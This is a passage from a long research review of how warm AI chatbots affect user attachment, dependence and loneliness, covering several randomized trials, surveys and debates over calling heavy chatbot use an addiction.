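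Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every chat how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, meaning sadness or upset when contact with the chatbot ends. Each Friday, people rated how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Warm versions minus cold versions |
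|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points after the first chat to about 4 by the twentieth, a fall of 62%. People slowly tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones. Companies that use the training methods described earlier and collect ratings after single conversations are therefore measuring a warm chatbot's appeal when it is highest.

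Separation distress rose in every group, by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good.

People's sense of being understood by the AI fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm versions, yet they were sadder to stop talking to it. Kirk and colleagues pointed to this decline as a difference from long marriages, where wanting something more while enjoying it less need not be a bad sign because attachment often deepens as novelty fades.

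Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told people that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took time and brought no extra pay, but 44% did it, and the odds were twice as high as after a single chat. Those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress.

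The warm and cold versions did not differ reliably on this test. The moderately warm version received the most goodbyes. The coldest version also received many, and 15.8% of people felt worse about the AI afterward. Some people were probably just being polite when they said goodbye. The evidence that warmth itself deepens attachment therefore comes mostly from questionnaires.

### Moderate warmth, memory and emotional talk

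Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (a multiplier of +0.5) and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very warm replies put people off, as an almost human robot face can.

Ordinary assistants may already be close to that peak. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model matched a multiplier of 0.28, nearer to +0.5 than to 0. This estimate is rough because an AI model did the scoring from single replies.

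People noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but memory had no reliable effect on how much they liked it and little effect on their attachment. Among chatbots without memory, people rated the warm versions 13 points higher than the cold ones for seeming to remember earlier conversations, which suggests that warmth can create much of the impression of a shared past. These results are better evidence than the interviews and comparisons with older chatbots described in the previous section, but several years of stored conversations might have a stronger effect than four weeks of notes.

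The subject of conversation mattered more for reliance than the chatbot's warmth did. People who discussed their feelings scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. If a company made its chatbot less warm, users who kept talking to it about their troubles could still come to rely on it.

### One more case for every 23 people

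Averages can hide people who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They treat the 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. To express how much warmth adds to that group, they use the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

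Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk among exposed people − risk among unexposed people)

The result was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones. Risks of about 25.2% and 20.8% would fit the published figures, because the difference is 4.4 percentage points and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23. When the researchers compared people who discussed their feelings with a warm version to people who debated policy with a cold one, the number fell to 11. That is a difference of about nine percentage points, or roughly 27% against 18%.

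By the same arithmetic, about a fifth of the people who talked to a cold chatbot also fitted the pattern. Warmth made it more common, but most of the cases would have occurred anyway. The classification also uses only the direction of change, so someone whose enjoyment fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone who was distraught. The "harm" in this formula is a pattern in people's ratings, whereas in medicine it is usually something like a stroke. Nobody has shown that this pattern leads to dependence later.

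### No measurable change in health

A month with a warm chatbot did not measurably improve or worsen people's health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and one for social health (loneliness and social contact). The warm and cold groups differed in emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily vary, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. They differed in social health by 0.04, with a margin of 0.06. The trial was large enough to rule out anything but a small average effect. Warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more right after a chat, but this advantage faded over the month.

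People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the policy group was slightly better off and the feelings group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that discussing feelings failed to provide a benefit rather than causing direct harm, though the comparison with people who talked to the AI once is between two trials, not between randomly assigned groups.

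The trial's design also made the kinds of harm that worry clinicians unlikely. Participants could use the chatbot for only one short session a day, so they could not stay up late talking to it, and the researchers could measure sadness and longing but not loss of control. The chatbot sent no notifications and did not pressure users to stay. Participants came from the general population, and few were likely to be as isolated as the loneliest users of companion apps.

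### Heavy use of ChatGPT

In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, by contrast, the 981 participants could talk to ChatGPT for as long as they liked each day. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three types of conversation. Some people got a personal prompt each day, such as what they were grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as whether remote work makes companies more productive, and the rest could talk about anything.

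The researchers have published two different accounts of these conditions' effects. In the first version, from March 2025, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. In the October 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the researchers detected no significant effects of mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes.

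One reason to be cautious about the first account is that it adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, which can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, an engaging voice might keep mildly curious people talking for 20 minutes a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Comparing the 20-minute users in the two groups would then mean comparing curious people with lonely ones, and the voice would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect. The second account is safer, but with only about 330 people using each mode, it can't rule out small effects.

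In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including more emotional dependence and problematic use. Newspapers picked up this finding, but it is only a correlation, like the link with loneliness in the same trial. People who need a chatbot to calm down will also open it more often. People who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to score higher on dependence, but their trust and attraction might be either a cause or a result of it.

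*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), a companion study by the same group, looked at ordinary use. According to Gizmodo, the researchers had data on almost 40 million interactions, followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months, and surveyed 4,076 users. OpenAI employees co-wrote both studies, so the company was partly examining its own product.

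OpenAI summarized the results by saying emotional engagement with ChatGPT is rare, because the vast majority of conversations contained no signs of empathy, affection or support. But the share of conversations doesn't show how many people engage this way. Someone who has 50 conversations about spreadsheets and one long one about a breakup has used ChatGPT for emotional support, yet 98% of their conversations would show no sign of it.

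Phang and colleagues also found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. The German technology site heise reported in *OpenAI study* that heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence and less contact with other people. If dependence is concentrated in a small group, an average over all users will barely reflect it, and a trial that recruits from the general public will include few people from that group.

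### The dispute over addiction

Some researchers already speak of chatbot addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which people described their own use as addictive. They attribute the appeal to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. They sorted 224 of the entries into three types of addiction.

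| Type | What holds the user | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | Stories and characters the user creates with the chatbot | 125 |
| Pseudosocial Companion | A bond with the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist | 86 |
| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | Endless questions and answers | 13 |

Affection is central only to the companion type, in which users described falling in love with a character or getting used to constant compliments. The largest group of users was absorbed in fiction. Many had struggled with excessive daydreaming before they found chatbots, which gave their fantasies a voice and a plot. Making chatbots less affectionate might not help these users much.

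In one of the more serious accounts, a person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, lost interest in old hobbies, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Shen and colleagues compared such reports with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's well-known list of six components of addiction. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% conflict with work or other parts of life, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% use of the chatbot to change mood. The symptoms Shen and colleagues list do not include the sixth component, tolerance, which means needing more and more for the same effect.

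The entries are good evidence that some people feel addicted to chatbots and suffer as a result, but weaker evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", kept only people who said they had the problem, and sorted many of the symptoms into categories taken from addiction research, so the results were likely to match addiction theory. The entries also cannot show how common the problem is.

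Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, read people's messages to their AI companions and avoided the word "addiction". They distinguish three things. Reliance is turning to an AI for emotional support, which can be harmless. Overreliance is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's own judgement. Relational harm is damage caused by the relationship, such as withdrawal from friends.

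Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 72 conversations (63.2%) and visible harm in 12 (10.5%). A single message was enough for a conversation to count, and fewer than one in ten of the users' messages contained an overreliance behaviour. The researchers concluded that these behaviours did not necessarily lead to harm, though some recurring combinations often appeared alongside it.

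Both percentages could be too high or too low. People chose whether to donate their chats, and those with the most painful ones may have kept them private. Harm such as lost sleep may never come up in a chat. The researchers also removed 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, because a character's despair is weak evidence of the user's. That was reasonable, but it excluded the most common type of use among Shen's self-described addicts.

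The sceptical case comes from a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the team examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none established either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

By strict standards, psychological attachment requires that a person want to stay close to someone, turn to them when distressed, draw on them for the confidence to explore the world, and feel distress when separated. By the same standards, addiction requires loss of control, use that crowds out the rest of life, or use that continues despite real harm. Kirk and colleagues showed that warmth increases separation distress and, to a lesser degree, the wish to bring problems to the AI. They did not test whether the AI made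 anyone more confident about exploring the world, or whether anyone tried to stop using it and failed.

The review's finding that studies have not shown addiction does not mean that addiction doesn't exist. The review covered work up to 2025, so it could not include Shen's study or Nguyen's. It was also not exhaustive, and the records of the original search were lost, so other researchers can't check how the team chose the 12 studies.

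De Freitas takes nearly the opposite view on attachment. A Harvard summary of his work describes AI companions as "hyper attachment objects" that in some respects exceed human partners, because they reply immediately and rarely reject anyone. It cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant felt closer to the people in their lives. The grief some users report when a companion disappears also suggests attachment. But people can feel very close to someone without relying on them for courage, so this evidence meets only part of the review's definition.

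Some of the disagreement comes from poor questionnaires. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) notes that researchers either adapt scales for social media or smartphone addiction or write their own. Some of the new scales measure strong emotional attachment but not signs of dependence. Others ask about symptoms such as craving and withdrawal, and may confuse emotional with practical dependence. A programmer with a deadline and a widower who talks to a companion chatbot every night might both agree that they feel anxious without AI. Either might also report the feeling of "incompleteness" when unable to reach an AI system that is described in a study covered by another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*

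The studies that use these scales are also mostly weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 studies of dependence and related problems. Sixteen provided weaker evidence, six moderate, and none stronger. Yan graded them alone, so another reader might have graded some differently.

On current evidence, "addiction" describes what some users of warm chatbots experience well, but it is too strong a word for most users. "Dependence" fits the trial results better, if it means some sadness at stopping and some wish to continue.

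### Evidence that would settle the question

A better trial would let people use a companion app freely for a year, giving half of them a warm version and the rest a plainer version that was equally helpful and agreeable. A year is needed because the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, the closest recognised diagnosis, usually requires problems lasting about 12 months. Clinicians who did not know which version each person had used could then interview everyone about whether they had struggled to control their use, neglected duties or kept using the app despite harm.

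To find out whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers would also have to randomly assign the amount of use, perhaps by limiting some volunteers to 15 minutes a day. They could ask everyone to stop for two weeks, much as Kraut and Yang did with ChatGPT users, and record who wanted to stop but couldn't. If people with the warm version missed it but stopped without trouble, and slept and worked as well as the others, their attachment would be fairly ordinary. If more of them failed to stop and lost sleep or jobs over it, the case for addiction would be much stronger.

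Such a trial would have to be large, because addiction is probably rare. If 1% of people became addicted to the plain version and 2% to the warm one, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people using warm versions and 800 using cold ones.

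## Experiments on whether chatbots reduce loneliness

Everyone in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues talked to a chatbot, so the trial could test whether warmth matters but not whether people are less lonely with a chatbot than without one. Testing that requires comparing chatbot users with people who spend their time on something else. Results so far conflict. People felt less lonely right after a 15-minute chat, but over two or three weeks chatbots reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence diary or playing word games. A month of personal conversations with AI made French adults lonelier, but severely lonely students in China became less lonely over five months with Replika.

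### Relief after a single chat

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), which reports four experiments with a companion chatbot called Jessie. In one, online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another worker, using YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers told a fifth group that Jessie was a person, and analysed only the 37% of that group who believed it. Everyone rated how lonely they felt on a 100-point scale before and after.

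| How people spent the 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with Jessie, believing it was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not statistically significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Jessie helped about as much as a person did. Psychologists often express such effects as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by how much people's scores ordinarily vary:

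d = difference in average score ÷ standard deviation

For Jessie this is about 6.8 ÷ 27, or 0.25, and for a person it is 0.24. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

Groups of about 50 are too small to establish that a chatbot and a person are equally good. The person was another paid worker who happened to be online, not a friend. If no partner turned up within a minute, the software moved the participant to the group that chatted with the disguised chatbot, so assignment was not entirely random. The researchers excluded about half the 601 recruits for failing a question about the survey, though the results were similar with them included.

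In a larger experiment to test why the chats help, 1,381 people each received one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was Jessie, now instructed to be caring and friendly. The second was a formal assistant that helped with many topics but offered no emotional response, and the third could only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the formal assistant, and did not change reliably with the limited chatbot.

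De Freitas and colleagues report an effect size (d) of 0.50 for Jessie compared with the limited chatbot. They divided the 9.2-point gap by the standard deviation of people's changes in loneliness, which makes the effect look twice as large as the one in the first experiment. Dividing by the standard deviation of loneliness itself, about 29 points, gives 0.32.

Their explanation is "feeling heard", the sense that someone has understood your thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. After the chat, people rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Feeling heard averaged 70.6 out of 100 with Jessie, 24.9 with the assistant and 11.5 with the limited chatbot. The researchers then estimated how much of Jessie's advantage came from feeling heard, using the same multiplication (a × b) as for curiosity in the farewell experiments.

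Jessie increased people's sense of being heard by 45.8 points more than the assistant did. The published results imply that each extra point was associated with about 0.13 points more relief from loneliness. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.1 points, nearly all of the 6.6-point difference in relief between the two chatbots. How competent people thought the chatbot was, for instance at keeping track of the conversation, mattered less.

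As with curiosity, people gave these ratings after the chat, so someone who had cheered up for another reason might have rated Jessie more kindly. The chatbots also differed in name, tone and length of reply, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of feeling heard.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked 713 people about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand prompted people to report an improvement. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had talked to Jessie and 36.9 among those who had the limited chatbot (d = 0.40), so being asked twice does not fully explain the relief.

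### Whether the relief lasts until the next day

If the relief wore off before the next visit, people would have a reason to keep coming back without becoming less lonely overall. The remaining experiment with Jessie, which lasted a week, offers a way to check whether this happens. Each day, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes and rated their loneliness before and after the chat. A control group of 362 people did not chat and rated their loneliness once a day.

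On average, a chat lowered loneliness from 36.6 to 30.7 (d = 0.20), with the largest drop on the first day. After chatting, people were about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but the results were similar when the dropouts were included.

The score before each chat is a better guide to lasting change, because it records how lonely people were when they came back. It averaged 36.6 over the week. The control group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5, so people with a chatbot seem to have started each session about as lonely as people without one. The gap between the groups also didn't widen over the week, as it should have if the benefits were adding up. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups, which De Freitas and colleagues suggest may be because people found it supportive to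 be asked every day how they felt.

### Two and three weeks against a diary, a stranger and word games

In the experiment with 296 first-semester students mentioned earlier, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared texting a chatbot with texting a real person over two weeks. Some students texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend that remembered earlier chats. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the rest wrote one sentence each day about their day. All the students completed the UCLA loneliness scale before the experiment and again on day 15.

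404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer. It fell by around 2% among those who talked to a chatbot named Sam, the same as among those who kept a journal. But students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, according to UBC Psychology.

Sam's result is evidence against the idea that feeling heard is enough to reduce loneliness. In an interview for Hepburn's *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li said the team had used GPT to rate about 2,000 daily conversations and found that Sam showed much more empathy than the human partners. But the students showed less empathy to Sam than to each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. A fellow student can also invite you to a game night,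 and about a third of the pairs exchanged contact details. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots also made people feel more understood without making them measurably less lonely.

Unlike Sam, the human pairs had the advantage of meeting briefly face to face before they began texting, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. This may have helped them trust each other.

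In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health in any of the surveys.

After one and two weeks, the Replika users did report a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, at about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 among the players. By the third week the difference had disappeared. The early difference might mean that Replika encouraged people to seek others out, or that it left them wanting company they weren't getting.

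Few participants kept using either chatbot after the trials. Four weeks after the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked 65 people from each group whether they had continued. Forty of the word-game players had (62%), compared with 14 of the Replika users (22%), and only six of those 14 were still using it. Li's team left the chat rooms open for an extra week, during which 33% of the student pairs, 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers continued. These people had not chosen a chatbot for themselves, though, and someone who downloads one because they are lonely may find it much harder to stop. The word games were also a demanding comparison because they offered a new puzzle every day.

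Both trials could have missed a small effect. Fewer than 80 people finished in each group of the Replika trial, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A single chat with Jessie gave much less relief than that. Li's groups were only slightly larger.

### A month in France and five months in China

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the economics research network CESifo, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) report an experiment with adults in France. They asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The sample was large enough, with 12,365 participants according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

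The instructions, which appear in the study's *Questionnaire*, let people use ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral or anything similar, talk for as long as they liked, and discuss their day, feelings, goals or worries. The control group could also use AI, and noted each day whether they had talked to it about personal matters. The researchers therefore randomised whether people were asked to confide in AI daily, not whether they had access to it.

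People who got the request became lonelier than the control group. They were also less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they still found the conversations pleasant and, on average, rated them more highly than the control group did.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan that the same researchers registered before the trial, lists possible reasons for either outcome. Talking to AI could help people sort out their feelings or keep them dwelling on their problems. It could encourage people to see friends or replace time with them, and a chatbot that sides with the user in a quarrel could make it harder to reconcile. The results fit the more negative possibilities, but the trial did not vary these mechanisms separately. Louis Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation might in some cases leave someone "slightly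 less inclined to go out".

The rise in loneliness may be slight. The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With 12,365 people, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.05. The loneliness scale runs from 3 to 9, and if people's scores typically vary by about two points, 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. A trial this large can find a statistically significant rise in loneliness that is too small for most people to notice.

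The comparison also included people who ignored the request, because dropping them would have made the groups less alike. Including them makes the average effect smaller. If only half of the group changed their habits, the effect on those who did would be about twice the average.

The only long trial with a positive result is by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo, who studied 120 severely lonely college students in China. Hedrih (2025) describes it in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. Half of the students used Replika following a detailed plan that included regularly sharing their emotional state, having deep conversations and completing psychological assessments. The others had access to counselling and mental-health events, and the researchers encouraged their teachers to pay more attention to them. The Replika group was less lonely after one, three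 and five months, and less socially anxious.

Hedrih reports that Lu and Guo divided the students randomly, but gives no details of the procedure. If students could choose their group, or if whole classes went into one group, the more hopeful or better-supported students could have ended up with Replika, which could have skewed the results. The two groups began with similar loneliness scores, which is reassuring, but they may still have differed in motivation.

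The table also includes the experiment described earlier in which ChatGPT users gave up AI.

| Study | People | Length | Compared with | When researchers measured loneliness | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single chat | 227 online workers | 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Just before and after | Fell 6.8 points out of 100 (7.1 with a person) |
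| De Freitas and colleagues, three chatbots | 1,381 adults | 15 minutes | A formal assistant or a limited chatbot | Just before and after | Fell 8.7 points (2.1 with the assistant) |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one rating | 713 adults | 15 minutes | A limited chatbot | Just after | 11.3 points lower |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 676 adults | 7 days | Loneliness questions only | Before and after each chat | 5.5 points lower after chats |
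| Li and colleagues | 296 new students | 14 days | Texting a peer or a one-sentence journal | Before, and on day 15 | Fell about 2%, like the journal (9% with a peer) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 21 days | Word games | Days 1, 7, 14 and 21 | No difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 28 days | Usual habits | Before, and after four weeks | Lonelier |
| Lu and Guo | 120 severely lonely students | 5 months | Counselling and other support | Start, then 1, 3 and 5 months | Less lonely |
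| Kraut and Yang | 625 ChatGPT users | 14 days | Giving up AI for one day | After the break, and two weeks later | Less lonely without AI |

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers asked about loneliness. In the experiments with Jessie, people reported how they felt minutes after a friendly chat, while the French participants answered about the past two weeks. A person can truthfully report feeling less lonely after a chat and still report a lonelier month. Something similar happened in Li's trial of Sam, a chatbot Li calls "a digital painkiller". Sam eased students' bad moods, but after two weeks their loneliness was no lower than with the journal.

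The two- and three-week trials do not really contradict the French one either. If confiding in AI raises loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, a trial with 155 people would almost certainly miss it.

A chatbot's measured benefit also depends on what it is compared with. In the first experiment with Jessie, comparing the groups' changes in loneliness gives the chatbot an advantage of 11.7 points over doing nothing, 3.7 over YouTube and none over a person. Doing nothing meant sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone or a pet, which made people lonelier. Li's journal and the word games were stricter comparisons because they also gave people a small daily task and the feeling of taking part in something.

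In the longest trials, the choice of control group could have exaggerated both benefits and harms. Lu and Guo gave one group a programme of regular activities and the other access to services that some students may never have used, so part of Replika's benefit could come from having a programme at all. In the French trial, the control group's only new daily task was keeping a log. Thinking about worries every day for a month might make people lonelier, whether they discuss them with ChatGPT or write them in a notebook. Researchers could have measured how much of the harm came from the AI by adding a third group that kept a diary on the same subjects.

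Expectations probably account for some of the relief. Nearly everyone knew whether they were talking to a chatbot, and most could guess what the researchers hoped to find. During the week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked another 246 people only to imagine the chats. These people predicted that each chat would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points, about three-quarters of the 5.9-point drop that real users reported. But in the 15-minute experiment, people ended up feeling less lonely than they had predicted, so expectations can't be the whole explanation.

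In longer trials, people may also overrate the help they get. The more humanlike Guingrich and Graziano's participants found Replika, the more they said it had helped their relationships, but their scores on a separate social health questionnaire showed no such pattern. Hedrih raises a similar worry about the Chinese students, who probably knew which group was supposed to improve. Hope of a benefit cannot explain why the French participants got lonelier. A belief that AI isolates people might have affected their answers, though it should have had less effect on how many dinners they remembered eating alone.

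Chatbots may also help very lonely people while doing little for everyone else. Only Lu and Guo recruited people because they were severely lonely. Most of Li's students were not, and people who score near the bottom of a loneliness scale have little room to improve. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that people who were lonelier beforehand felt relief in De Freitas's experiments. However, very lonely people tend to score lower the next time whatever they do, because some were having an unusually bad week when they first answered. A properly randomised comparison group removes this problem, which is another reason the missing details of the Chinese study matter.

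There is little other evidence on this question. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 Replika users who were more vulnerable, tending to be lonelier and have lower self-esteem, with 47 who were less vulnerable. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of Li's study, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. The French trial is large enough to test this idea, and Fréget and colleagues planned from the start to compare lonelier participants with less lonely ones.

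### Research chatbots and commercial apps

None of these experiments tested notifications, and the most favourable short-term results come from Jessie, a chatbot with little in common with a commercial companion app. It had no purchases, levels or daily rewards. It opened each chat with a greeting, and in the week-long experiment it also sent a message such as "Are you still there?" when someone had been silent for two minutes. Sam was also a research chatbot, though it ran on Discord, an ordinary messaging app.

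The French participants chose their own tools, presumably with their usual settings. Lu and Guo used Replika, but Hedrih does not mention notifications in describing their study. Guingrich and Graziano do not say whether their participants had Replika's notifications on, and participants could use the website instead of the app. The researchers also sent reminders, daily in the first week and then every three or four days, and paid participants a $10 bonus for each week in which they took part every day. The reminders and bonuses would have made any effect of Replika's own notifications hard to detect. Once the payments stopped, 51 of the 65 Replika users who answered the follow-up did not continue using it, despite any notifications they received.

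## Loneliness and well-being among people who already use companions

Most of the trials described so far gave a chatbot to people who had not sought one out. People who choose a companion app and still use it a year later may benefit more than trial participants, or may suffer harm that takes longer than a month to appear. Experience also seems to affect how people respond to a chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 companion users a plain new chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, their impressions of it were becoming more like their impressions of their own companions.

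Researchers can survey existing users once, follow them over time or read what they write online. Because these people chose to use a chatbot, any link with loneliness may reflect reverse causation, in which lonely people seek out chatbots. Chatbots could also make the same people lonelier, and a single survey can't separate the two.

### Surveys of users at one point in time

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; later published in Nature Human Behaviour) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Participants answered six questions about their well-being, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support from others and belonging. Of these, 237 also donated chats for an extra $20 each, providing 464,687 messages in total.

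The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, and the results show how unreliable people's stated reasons can be.

| Sign of companionship use | How common it was | Difference in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Chose companionship as the main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 |
| Described a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 |
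| Had companionship conversations in the donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 for each standard deviation more of them |

Using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being on all three measures, even among people who used chatbots equally intensively. Those who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored between a third and a half of a standard deviation lower, depending on how one reads the paper's units.

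More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, by 0.27 for each standard deviation increase in intensity. But five of the seven questions about intensity were about feelings and habits, such as how attached people were to their chatbots and how much chatbots had become part of their day. People who tend to answer questions cheerfully would score high on both intensity and well-being. In the models based on donated chats, intensity was not reliably associated with well-being.

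Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who used a companion chatbot at least weekly, mostly Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier, but the correlation was 0.10, which means session length accounts for only about 1% of the variation in loneliness. How often people used the chatbot had no detectable link to loneliness.

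Once the researchers adjusted for personality, social networks and problematic use, even the link between session length and loneliness was no longer statistically significant. Having few social contacts and being prone to worry were much more closely linked to loneliness. But adjusting for problematic use could hide some harm. If long sessions lead to use that people can't control, and that makes them lonely, the adjustment removes part of the effect of long sessions. The researchers estimated this indirect effect separately, and it was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations.

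### Following the same people for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same people four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. Between 26% and 30% of participants in each survey reported some social use.

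Participants also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of how connected they were to other people.

With repeated surveys, researchers can compare people with themselves. A model of changes within each person starts by subtracting that person's own average from every answer. Take an imaginary participant, Ana:

| | Survey 1 | Survey 2 | Survey 3 | Survey 4 | Average |
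|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats per month | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference from her average | −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | |
| Isolation (0 to 10) | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Difference from her average | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | |

Ana chatted more than usual at the second survey and felt more isolated than usual at the third. Suppose Ben has 20 more chats a month than Ana and scores 4 points higher on isolation at every survey. His differences from his own average are then the same as Ana's, so whatever makes him lonelier in general doesn't affect an analysis of those differences. Comparing Ben directly with Ana, however, would make heavy use look harmful.

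The model then uses everyone's differences to estimate two equations:

Isolation now = a × isolation last time + b × chatbot use last time

Chatbot use now = c × chatbot use last time + d × isolation last time

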